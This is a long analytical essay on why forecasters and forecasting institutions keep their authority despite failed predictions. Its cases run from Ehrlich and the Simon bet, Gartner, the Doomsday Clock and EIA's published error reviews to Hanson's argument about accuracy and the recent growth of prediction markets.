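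The 99 periods don't show that Ehrlich was right and unlucky, because they overlap heavily and so contain far less information than 99 separate bets would. The decade from 1950, for example, shares nine years with the decade from 1951. According to an earlier count that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten non-overlapping decades by large margins, and would also have won a single bet on the whole century. Kiel and colleagues' own result favours Ehrlich partly because metal prices jumped after 2000. *Better lucky than good*, which analyses the bet as a financial trade, finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had put the basket together carefully. Whoever wins, one decade of metal prices is very weak evidence about whether the world is running out of resources, and even weaker evidence about famine.

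People remember the bet between Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon much better than the later ones that never took place. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he refused them all. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he objected that they weren't really about human welfare. A later scoring of the proposed bets largely favoured Ehrlich.

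The famine forecast is a clearer failure than the bet, because Ehrlich put dates on it. His defences resemble those Tetlock catalogued. In a 2009 article about *The Population Bomb*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich complained that critics had treated the book's imaginary scenarios as predictions, and said that the book had been too optimistic. In 2015 he told the *New York Times* that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. The point about scenarios is fair for some passages of the book, but the 1967 article was not a scenario. The point about timing is less persuasive because he named 1985 himself.

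A defender could also say that the warning helped to prevent the disaster. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credits the book with encouraging access to contraception worldwide, but also says the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. However, most of the people the world had to feed by the late 1970s were already alive when the book came out, so fewer births could have done little to avert a famine due that soon.

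Ehrlich's career shows that one person can have several kinds of authority. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he won a MacArthur Fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields that the Nobel prizes leave out. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) quotes the Crafoord citation, which honours his research on fragmented populations and their chances of survival, not his predictions of famine. Some of his many other prizes were for environmental work, where it is harder to separate the science from the warnings.

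His media appearances are better evidence that people still wanted his forecasts. He appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times, according to Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026). The early appearances came before the famine deadline, so they don't show that he kept his audience after the forecast failed. But in 2023, almost forty years after the deadline, the news programme *60 Minutes* featured him in a report on impending environmental disaster.

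Ehrlich's failed forecast was one of the best-known facts about him, and even the headline of Dorling's obituary of him mentions it, so forgetfulness can't explain why he kept his authority. His critics remembered the miss, and his admirers either excused it or cared more about the general warning than about the date. We can't tell which from his career, but experiments that show people a forecaster's record test the question more directly.

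### When Prophecy Fails

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) seemed to show that a failed forecast can strengthen people's belief. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group undercover, along with several paid observers. They reported that when no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. They also reported that committed believers kept their faith and that the group, which had avoided reporters, began to seek them out. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. According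 to the theory, people who have given up a great deal for a belief can ease this discomfort by persuading others to share it.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes, some of them newly unsealed, and concluded that its main claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's most important followers, had sent out announcements of the prophecy, and a magazine had published two of his letters. Three days before the flood date, Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

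The book also treated similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman who had come to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after the saucers had once failed to arrive when expected, Martin spent an hour and a half explaining it to an air force sergeant. The book presents the salesman's visit as part of a period of little recruiting, and the sergeant's visit as an example of the new enthusiasm.

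The researchers also interfered. The group believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had special spiritual standing. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and, when Riecken asked for help with his doubts, told him passionately that he had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then returned and said his faith was restored. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. The book's best evidence for how believers explain away a failed prophecy therefore came after one of its authors had pressed them to do it.

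Afterwards the group broke up. By Christmas Day, one of the paid observers saw no sign of recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her followers later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly also lists studies of other groups whose predictions failed, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses. These studies generally found that recruitment or commitment stayed the same or fell. He argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive because surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that broke up, just as winning coin-tossers are easier to notice than losing ones.

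The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research. Some of his evidence is indirect, since people can stop talking about a belief without giving it up. He accepts that the group kept its belief for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. But his case against the central claim of *When Prophecy Fails* is strong, because much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The book can no longer serve as evidence that failed forecasts usually make believers more committed. It still shows that people can produce an explanation for a failure within hours, at least when someone they respect encourages them.

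Martin's later life fits the idea of a forgotten record better than the book does. She took the name Sister Thedra, moved west and kept channelling messages from space for new students. Kelly found no sign that any of her followers from 1954 had stayed with her. The new students wrote that they understood very little of what had happened in those years, because most of them had been too young to remember or not yet born.

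## How an institution's name replaces a track record

Dorothy Martin's later students trusted her without knowing much about the flood that never came. People who rely on a large forecasting organisation often know just as little about its past forecasts, but they know its name. Christopher May, a professor who worked on IT projects at Lancaster University, recalls in a book review for LSE that people there often mentioned what "Gartner" had suggested. It took him a while to realise that Gartner was a private consultancy and not one of his colleagues.

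When people can't judge a forecast, they can reasonably judge its source instead. Hardly anyone can check a model of the American energy market, and nobody will know the outcome of a long-range forecast for at least ten years. Presumed credibility is trust based on a source's status or affiliation, and experienced credibility is trust based on the accuracy its audience has seen. A national weather service has both, since people can compare its forecasts with the weather every day. A famous organisation that describes the world of 2050 may have only presumed credibility, perhaps earned through work other than forecasting.

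In medicine and law, exams and professional bodies help outsiders decide whom to trust. In *Industry Analysts*, Williams and Pollock (2015) found that firms that advise on technology markets have no such system and rely on their brands instead. When some analysts tried to set up a professional structure, Gartner opposed it. James Governor, the head of a smaller firm, told the researchers that "an analyst business is just something that certifies people as able to be analysts".

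### Gartner

Gideon Gartner, a former Wall Street financial analyst, founded Gartner in 1979 to help organisations decide which technology to buy. By 2013 its annual revenue was almost $1.8 billion, about six times that of its nearest rival, Forrester. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) call Gartner a "promissory organisation", meaning an intermediary that routinely makes many claims about the future and helps shape the markets it describes. They divide its work into three kinds, which differ in influence and in how hard Gartner defends them.

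| Kind of work | Example | Influence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructural knowledge | Defining a type of software and deciding which firms sell it | Strong and lasting | Gartner moves slowly and sticks to its categories |
| Statements and their world | Ranking the firms in a market | Strong but disputed | Gartner defends its methods in detail |
| Visions let loose | Predicting where an industry is heading | Usually temporary | Few people check, and mistakes don't seem to harm Gartner's reputation |

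Pollock and Williams saw the power of Gartner's categories while one of them spent almost a year observing an English council, which they call Melchester. The council was choosing software to manage its dealings with residents. Its staff liked the offer from a two-year-old company, "NewVendor", but none of them had heard of it, so an IT manager asked Gartner about it. A Gartner analyst replied that nobody in the British office knew NewVendor. Two American specialists, who took 400 to 500 calls from clients a year, didn't know it either. The analyst wrote that the proposal was not "necessarily in the best interests" of the council.

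NewVendor said it hadn't sought analysts' attention because they had no category for its product. Gartner answered that established firms already offered the same thing. After a long argument about categories, another Gartner analyst met the company, was "impressed", and told the council not to read too much into the fact that Gartner hadn't heard of it. But some of the council's team had turned against NewVendor, and the council soon dropped it.

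The council had some reason to worry, because a supplier that specialists have never come across, despite talking to hundreds of clients, probably has few customers and may not survive long enough to maintain its software. The council was also nervous about NewVendor before it called Gartner, so Gartner may not have decided the matter. Still, the analyst who gave Gartner's first opinion had not examined the product, and that opinion seems to have influenced the council more than the view of the analyst who had met the company.

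Gartner's best-known ranking, the Magic Quadrant, charts suppliers by their "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". It is partly a forecast, since buyers want to know whether a supplier will still be investing in its product years from now. Gartner also encourages buyers to judge suppliers this way. One of its analysts told a conference that these two qualities should make up about half of a buyer's criteria. Pollock and Williams call this creating a "world" in which the ranking makes sense.

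Much of Gartner's evidence comes from conversations with customers. At one conference, an analyst told an IT manager that another customer of the supplier "SoftCo" was £2 million over budget and hadn't started installing the software. The manager replied that the customer was inexperienced with this kind of system. Suppliers accuse Gartner of bias, and one critic points out that every company it reports on is a current or potential source of revenue.

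Gartner defends itself with procedures that resemble those of a university. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that a report took 42 days to publish, and that as many as 17 people might review a controversial one. He called the firm's methods "pseudo-academic". This internal review happens before publication, so it can catch careless reasoning but can't show whether earlier forecasts came true. According to Williams and Pollock, whether Gartner's claims hold up over time matters less as a test of its expertise than whether clients find the advice useful and renew their subscriptions.

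### How failed predictions lapse

At an annual conference attended by more than 200 IT practitioners, a Gartner analyst called Bob reviewed his old predictions. In 1996 he had said, "By 2001 distance learning will be a mainstream activity on 80% of the campuses." About ten years later, he asked the audience whether this had come true. Very few people raised their hands for yes, and many more did for no. He then asked how many campuses had a large share of courses taught partly online. A few more hands went up, and he concluded that "part of it is coming".

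Bob had also predicted that Western Governors University, an online university backed by a group of American states, would have a dramatic impact on higher education. The audience laughed at the name. He replied that he had said at the time that the university would be a success even if it never offered a course, because it would make other universities think about technology. It is hard to see what would have counted as a failure by that standard. The university later grew to more than 100,000 students, so a later audience might have been kinder to the prediction. The audience also laughed at a third prediction, that IT would bring significant savings. Bob said that savings sometimes happened, but IT departments got no credit for them.

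Other scholars had argued that broken promises about technology can ruin the reputations of individuals and whole fields. Pollock and Williams suggest that this doesn't happen with Gartner's more speculative predictions, since one analyst, Bob, could discuss his mistakes in public and get friendly laughter. But a single talk is weak evidence, especially since Bob chose the slides and nobody asked the audience whether they trusted him more or less afterwards. Some may have trusted him more for admitting his mistakes.

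Most failed predictions never get even this much attention, partly because there are so many. Pollock and Williams say that many of the larger analyst firms make dozens of claims a day. At two dozen per working day, a firm would make about 30,000 in five years. By the time anyone can check a five-year prediction, clients are reading new ones about different technologies and have long since made the purchase the old one was meant to inform. A client who wanted a track record would need to find the original wording of a fair sample of predictions and decide whether each had come true, while the firm has plenty of successes to advertise.

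In the late 1990s, Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* compared old predictions with what had happened. Gartner had expected most of the leading tools for automated software design to support a newer style of programming by 1994, but that took until 1998. Its rival IDC had forecast in 1996 that the world semiconductor market would reach $300 billion in two years, and the actual figure was about $125 billion. The analysts did well on established technologies such as mainframes and storage. But the article found many predictions hard to rate as clear failures or total successes because they were worded so cautiously. In 1996, for example, Gartner warned that more than half of the vendors in the market would close or be taken over within five years, which didn't help a customer decide which vendor to avoid.

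In 1997 Gartner had also evaluated 400 of its own planning assumptions from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate. It took this as a sign that it was striking the right balance between stating the obvious and making harder predictions. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 71% is good. Computerworld concluded that customers got their money's worth on the major trends, but should trust the predictions less as they became more detailed or reached further ahead.

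All of these predictions covered about five years or less, so clients could check them much more easily than long-range forecasts. If Gartner could keep its reputation despite its misses, an organisation that forecasts twenty years ahead should find it even easier to keep its own.

### Global Trends and the Doomsday Clock

From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council published a report called *Global Trends* every four or five years, looking fifteen to twenty years ahead. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, explains in QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that the series aimed to highlight developments that future policymakers might face. He defends it by pointing out that past editions identified the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

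Nobody seems to have scored the series systematically, which would mean counting its misses as well as its hits. Before the 2012 edition, the council commissioned academics to look for blind spots and biases in earlier ones, which is useful but doesn't produce a score. A list of possibilities is also very hard to get wrong. About five pandemics, four of them influenza, occurred in the century or so up to 2020. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any twenty-year period is about 63%, so mentioning the possibility is a useful reminder to governments to prepare but doesn't show much foresight.

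In August 2025, ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, abolished the group that wrote the Global Trends reports. It said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's priorities. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials thought the real problem was that the report's warnings about climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Neither explanation concerns whether earlier forecasts had come true.

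The Doomsday Clock expresses the danger of a man-made global catastrophe as a number of minutes or seconds to midnight. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set it to 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been. The first paragraph of the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) mentions Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and eight Nobel laureates, and calls the Clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability. The Clock was first set in 1947, at seven minutes. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew it, explained that "it looked good to my eye," according to Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*.

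The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' main defence is that the Clock isn't a forecast. In its FAQ, reposted by TRANSCEND, the Bulletin says that it studies past events and existing trends and is "not predicting the future". Elsewhere, it calls the Clock a metaphor. Yet its 2026 statement says that delay increases "the probability of catastrophe", which is a claim about the future. In *The Trouble with Doomsday*, Rühle (2017) notices the same tension. He writes that the Clock doesn't represent accurate scientific forecasting, but that its defenders insist its setting comes from intense deliberation by a board with many Nobel laureates.

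Nobody can score the Doomsday Clock, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doesn't say what probability 85 seconds to midnight stands for, or over what period. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't refute it, since even a 1% risk every year since 1947 would have left about a 45% chance of reaching 2026 safely. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is probably the nearest thing to a test. The Clock stood at seven minutes throughout, much further from midnight than it is today, and the Bulletin moved it back to twelve minutes the following year. The crisis lasted only thirteen days, so a symbol that changes at most once a year could hardly have reflected it. That is also a reason not to treat the Clock as a measurement, even though the Bulletin consults Nobel laureates about it.

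### Why forecasters follow the crowd, and when they exaggerate

People who work for respected institutions have a reputation to protect, which affects what they forecast. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein used a mathematical model to explain why a manager might ignore good evidence and copy someone else. They assume that able managers tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes, while less able managers respond to noise. Being wrong alone therefore hurts a manager's reputation more than making the same mistake as another manager, because two able managers can both be unlucky.

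A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of all forecasters are skilled. The skilled ones all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and the others toss coins. An audience watches two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no question and assumes that both are saying what they think. Once the answer is known, the audience should revise each forecaster's initial 50% chance of being skilled as follows.

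| Result for the forecaster | Chance that the forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, and the other is right too | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, and the other is wrong too | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Two skilled forecasters always agree, so when one forecaster is wrong and the other is right, at least one of them is unskilled. If only the forecaster who was wrong is skilled, the chance of this result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If only the other one is skilled, it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and if neither is, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. These three pairings are equally common, so the chance that the mistaken forecaster is skilled is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.25), or 13%.

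Suppose one forecaster has already answered "yes", and the other has evidence for "no". Their evidence is equally good, so each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The second forecaster's expected reputation is about 56% if she agrees (the average of 65% and 46%), but only 33% if she disagrees. She therefore says "yes", and the audience never hears about her evidence. The two institutions then appear to confirm each other, even though the second has added no information.

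The result depends on skilled forecasters making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a wrong answer would leave a forecaster at 29% whether or not the other was also wrong. An audience that suspects copying should also give less credit for agreement. But shared mistakes are common. Computerworld found that many of the big analyst firms missed the rise of the World Wide Web, and that everybody "from the World Bank on down" missed the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Those misses may show only that the events were hard to foresee, which is why an audience would tend to forgive them.

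In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared two kinds of incentive. One is the desire to have the market think that a forecaster is well informed. A forecaster with unusual evidence expects the outcome to be less extreme than the evidence suggests, and wants the market to believe that the evidence matched the outcome. If the market takes forecasts at face value, the forecaster gains by moving towards the consensus. Once the market understands this, forecasts are no longer biased towards the consensus, but they become less precise.

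In the other, only the most accurate forecasters win a prize, so they exaggerate their differences. Suppose a prize is split equally among whichever of 50 forecasters correctly say whether a recession is coming, and everyone knows that the chance is 20%. If the other 49 say "no recession", the last one can expect 1.6% of the prize (0.8 ÷ 50) by agreeing and 20% by predicting a recession alone. He should therefore predict a recession, even though he thinks he will probably be wrong. Awards for the year's best forecaster, and news coverage of whoever foresaw the last crash, create a similar temptation.

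Being wrong alone would hurt an established institution more than an unknown pundit, who has more to gain from being right alone. Gartner seems to respond to both incentives. Gideon Gartner thought conventional market research could encourage "herd behavior" and told his analysts to argue for explicit positions. One of them told Williams and Pollock that Gartner teaches its analysts to provoke people, but he also described the firm as "fast followers not leaders". Careers can also distort forecasts. Williams and Pollock cite research showing that financial analysts tend to overestimate growth, which some scholars attribute to imitation and others to optimists having better chances of promotion.

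Both economic models assume that the audience eventually sees the outcome. With a long-range forecast, the audience may wait decades, and in the meantime it can only compare the forecaster with other forecasters. A forecaster who disagrees with a respected consensus may therefore look incompetent for most of a career before events can prove them right.

### Institutions that publish their errors

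The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects American energy production, use and prices decades ahead, and regularly compares its old projections with what happened. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) covers projections made since 1994. Projections of total energy use missed by 9.2% on average. Those for electricity from coal missed by 48.8% and were too high 97.8% of the time, while those for solar power missed by 46.2% and were too low about 80% of the time. For 20 of the 31 measures, the projections were too high more often than too low.

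EIA explains its errors by pointing out that its main projection assumes current laws will stay the same. For example, the projections assumed that tax credits for wind and solar power would expire, but Congress repeatedly extended them. This excuse is better than most because EIA published the assumption in advance, but it doesn't explain every error. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) shows that natural gas production in some years exceeded even the projections that assumed unusually plentiful supply, mainly because drilling for shale gas became much more productive. The same review replaces the earlier tables of percentage errors with charts, although EIA has released a larger data file that lets readers calculate the errors themselves.

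EIA also says that its projections aren't predictions. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* renamed the main projection from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline" because people kept mistaking it for the most likely outcome. The new name should help prevent that mistake, which is easy to make when governments and companies use the figures for planning. But it also makes future errors easier to dismiss, so the reviews remain important.

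Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* is a much weaker check. The company chose four hits and two misses, graded them itself and gave no overall score. One hit was clear, as the satellite internet service Starlink reached the 6 million customers Forrester had predicted. Forrester also counted as a hit its prediction that three out of four companies trying to build ambitious AI agent systems on their own would fail. As evidence, it cited a report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on their investments in generative AI, and estimated that spending on agents was "in the same ballpark". That report didn't measure how many companies had tried to build such systems alone and failed. The review begins and ends with an invitation to sign up for the next year's predictions, so Forrester evidently doesn't expect it to deter customers.

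There is little sign that publishing its errors has hurt EIA's standing either. Its administrator calls the reviews "a marvelous innovation in transparency", and staff cited them as a strength when launching the 2026 projections. The Department of Energy's *DOE Statement on EIA Annual Energy Outlook* (2025) attacked that year's edition as a reflection of the previous administration's policies. The department, which wanted more coal production, didn't mention that EIA had been overestimating coal for years. The 2025 edition was also unusually short, but a former EIA administrator quoted by Latitude Media blamed upheaval across the federal government.

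These cases can't show that candour is harmless. The law requires EIA to publish its projections, and planners may use them because no free alternative is as detailed. Many may never have opened a retrospective. Researchers would need to show a bad record to some people and not to others to find out whether it lowers trust in a respected institution.

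## What audiences want from forecasts besides accuracy

Vague wording, poor memory and a respected name can all make forecasters seem more accurate than they are, but some buyers may not be fooled. They may want forecasts for another reason, like the general who wanted worthless weather forecasts "for planning purposes". Planners who use EIA's projections, for example, may know about the errors and not mind them, because the projections give everyone in the energy business the same starting figures.

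In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Philip Tetlock said that accuracy "is often not the first thing" people want from forecasters. They also want entertainment, reassurance about their ideology and protection from regret. An official who expects to be blamed for missing a pandemic, for example, may prefer a forecaster who exaggerates the risk. Speaking in March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading, Tetlock pointed out that epidemiologists had been warning of such an outbreak for about twenty years but had to compete for attention with more entertaining people.

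### Robin Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson took this idea further in *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?*, his 2011 reply to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound. He had been trying to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as when a project will be finished, and the prices of the bets serve as forecasts. The companies usually accepted that these markets were cheap and more accurate than their existing methods, but still didn't want them. A reporter also told him that a large media firm in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested.

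Hanson reasoned that accurate forecasts must either cost more or be worth less than they seem to. He focused on the second possibility and suggested that forecasting is only a small part of what people want from pundits, academics and managers. Pundits entertain readers, who can also show they are well informed by quoting the same few famous names. Hedgehogs benefit because a pundit with one clear philosophy is easy to classify and side with. Academics win respect by mastering difficult methods, and their students and patrons gain prestige by association.

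Managers need to inspire their staff and hold together a coalition behind each project, and an accurate forecast can make both harder. Suppose a team works hardest when it thinks it has about an even chance of meeting a deadline. If an internal prediction market puts the chance at 10%, some of the team may give up. If the project then fails, the market's prices are also a permanent record that the manager went ahead despite colleagues' doubts.

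If Hanson is right, better ways of scoring forecasts will change little by themselves. He compares the problem to punctuality. In some cultures people kept arriving late long after clocks had become reliable, because nobody thought less of them for it. Track records matter only if people lose respect for forecasters with bad ones. Hanson hoped public betting could help make that loss of respect customary.

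His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the companies may have refused simply because they thought a prediction market would be too little more accurate than a decent sales model to bother with. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects that sport is an unusually hard test, because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. In the study, adding the teams' win–loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, a respectable gain by comparison. Alexander also estimates that skilled forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 points on the Brier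 score, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. So a company might gain more from an internal market than the study suggests, but it would have to try one to find out. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have tried internal markets, though only on a small scale, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

Gardner and Tetlock largely agreed with Hanson, but put more of the blame on the forecasters. A famous columnist who entered a fair contest would probably do about as well as attentive readers and worse than a simple trend rule. Any result short of the fans' idealised image would hurt the columnist's reputation, so the sensible choice is not to enter. But the columnist has reason to fear this only if a poor result would disappoint the fans, which means they care about accuracy to some extent. Hanson himself says people pretend to care about accuracy more than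 they do, and pretending would have little point if nobody valued it. His argument therefore seems stronger for managers, who may have good reasons not to want an accurate forecast, than for readers of newspaper columns.

### Forecasts that coordinate investment

Sociologists of technology have found a more constructive use for forecasts. Pollock and Williams, who review this research, quote Harro van Lente's view that when someone sketches a future, "others will find reasons to participate". A shared expectation helps inventors raise money, gives engineers a direction and builds agreement about opportunities and risks. Mads Borup and colleagues argue that little innovation happens without such expectations. Frank Geels and Wim Smit add that early promises are often too optimistic because people make them to attract sponsors and political attention, rather than out of ignorance. In *Imagined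 Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert makes a similar argument about the whole economy. Investors often can't calculate what will happen, so they rely on convincing stories about the future, which also help them coordinate.

Suppose a chipmaker and an equipment supplier must each decide whether to invest $100 million in a new kind of chip. Each will receive $150 million if both invest and the technology works, and nothing otherwise. If the technology is certain to work but each company sees only a 50% chance that the other will invest, each expects to receive $75 million and stays out. If a famous forecast convinces each company that the other is 80% likely to invest, the expected receipts rise to $120 million and both go ahead. The forecast can do this without any evidence behind it, as long as each company knows that the other takes it seriously.

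Moore's law is the usual real-world example of a performative forecast, meaning one that changes the outcome because people believe it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Van Lente calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies believed that chips would keep shrinking and expected their competitors to believe it too, so they kept paying for the research that made it happen.

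Pollock and Williams warn against taking this too far. If belief were enough, any rumour could come true once enough trusted people had repeated it. In the invented example, even if each company is certain that the other will invest, the investment pays only if the technology has more than a two-thirds chance of working (100 ÷ 150). A forecast can give companies confidence in each other, but it can't make the technology work. Moore had data to extrapolate from, and engineers had to solve a long series of problems to keep up with his prediction. By 2015 Intel said that its doubling time was closer to two and a half years, although few companies had more reason to believe in Moore's law.

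Performative forecasts, which influence the outcomes they predict, are hard to score fairly. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how a mathematical theory of option prices affected financial markets, points out that using a theory can make the world fit it better or worse. A warning of heavy traffic may turn out false because it sends drivers to other roads, even though it was a good forecast when made. Moore's law would score well, but nobody knows how much of its success came from foresight and how much from its influence on the chip industry.

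People might use a long-range forecast without checking it because it helps them coordinate. They benefit as soon as others act on it, though the outcome may be decades away. Accuracy still matters. If Moore's law had been badly wrong, the companies that relied on it would have lost a great deal of money, and a more accurate forecast that was equally well known would have served them better.

### Scenario planning

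Scenario planners describe several possible futures without saying which one will happen. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American think tank RAND, made the method famous in the 1950s with detailed stories about how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues used it at the oil company Shell. In one of their scenarios, oil-producing countries raised prices sharply, and in the winter of 1973–74 the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Wack later wrote that they had aimed to change how managers saw the world, so that managers would notice a development like the price rise early and respond well. By this standard, a scenario that never happens can still succeed if it leads to better decisions.

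The claim is reasonable, but the Shell story is weak evidence for it. It concerns one company in one crisis, and people might never have told it if oil prices had stayed low. Admirers of the method say it doesn't matter whether a scenario comes true, but their favourite example is one that did. A better test would compare decisions at many similar companies, only some of which had used scenarios. Even then, well-run companies may be more likely both to plan carefully and to make good decisions, so the fairest test would randomly assign which managers worked through the scenarios.

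Scenarios can also make people's judgement worse. Gardner and Tetlock cite evidence that experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. People may think a dam collapse causing mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only a 33% chance. A reader who studies four vivid and incompatible futures may judge each to be 40% likely, for an impossible total of 160%.

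Readers sometimes mistake a scenario for a prediction. EIA found this with its "Reference case", and Paul Ehrlich complained that his critics had done it with his scenarios. A manager who makes this mistake with one vivid scenario may prepare for that future and neglect the others. The planners who wrote it can truthfully say they never predicted that future, but that doesn't help the manager. If planners claim to improve decisions, they should let someone check those decisions.

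### John Cochrane's defence of simple principles

In another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist John Cochrane argued that experts can understand the world well and still be bad at guessing what will happen next, because some events should be unpredictable. If everyone knew that share prices would rise tomorrow, they would buy today, and prices would rise today instead. If people knew that a bank run would start tomorrow, they would withdraw their money now.

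Cochrane says that most economists spend their time on conditional forecasts, such as how much revenue a new tax would raise. Unlike ordinary forecasts, these require an understanding of cause and effect. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicts recessions well, but a government couldn't prevent one by forcing the gap to change. As Cochrane puts it, "Forcing the weather forecaster to lie will not produce a sunny weekend." He thinks a few simple principles, such as supply and demand, work best for conditional forecasts because policy debates overwhelm people with detail. His hero is the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high.

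Friedman's success is impressive, but Cochrane chose the example knowing how it had turned out, and other economists with simple principles have been wrong. Hanson replied that conditional forecasts can be scored too, by waiting to see which conditions come true. If each condition has a one-in-four chance of being met, a researcher needs about 400 forecasts to get 100 that can be scored. Gardner and Tetlock add that governments seldom adopt exactly the policy a forecaster had in mind, which makes it easy to excuse a wrong forecast. They think Cochrane's idea deserves a test but doubt that hedgehogs would win it.

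Cochrane also recommends preparing for many possible events instead of planning around the likeliest one. A nuclear power station, for example, should keep fuel for its backup generators whether or not anyone expects an accident. This is good advice, but it still depends on forecasts, because a precaution such as evacuating before a flood is worth taking only if the danger is likely enough. Cochrane accepts this and says forecasts are useful for giving people better probabilities. He objects instead to forecasts that name a single outcome and encourage everyone to rely on it.

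### The growth of prediction markets

The recent boom in public prediction markets may seem surprising if people care as little about accuracy as Hanson suggested. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Monthly trading on the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, was under $5 billion in September 2025. It was around $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), and had reached $53 billion by July, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). These totals exaggerate how much money people spend, because they count each contract as $1 even if the buyer paid 5 cents.

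Sport has made up 80% of Kalshi's trading volume and 39% of Polymarket's since July 2024. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) attributes much of July's record to the football World Cup. Kalshi set new records when the American football season began, and *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season* (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026) reports that 61% of that weekend's volume came from bets that combine several outcomes. The election figures below come from *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026).

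| What people traded on | Volume |
|---|---|
| 2024 US elections, both platforms | $8.5 billion |
| Everything on Kalshi, first full weekend of the 2026 football season | Nearly $5 billion |
| Winner of the 2026 World Cup, Polymarket only | About $4 billion |
| 2028 US elections so far, both platforms | $3.1 billion |
| 2026 US midterm elections, both platforms | $2.7 billion |

For most Polymarket users, trading looks like a hobby. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed almost 12,000 accounts for six weeks. The typical user made 46 trades, averaging $6.50 each, and roughly broke even. People who traded mainly on sport typically made 69 trades, while those who traded mainly on politics made 13.

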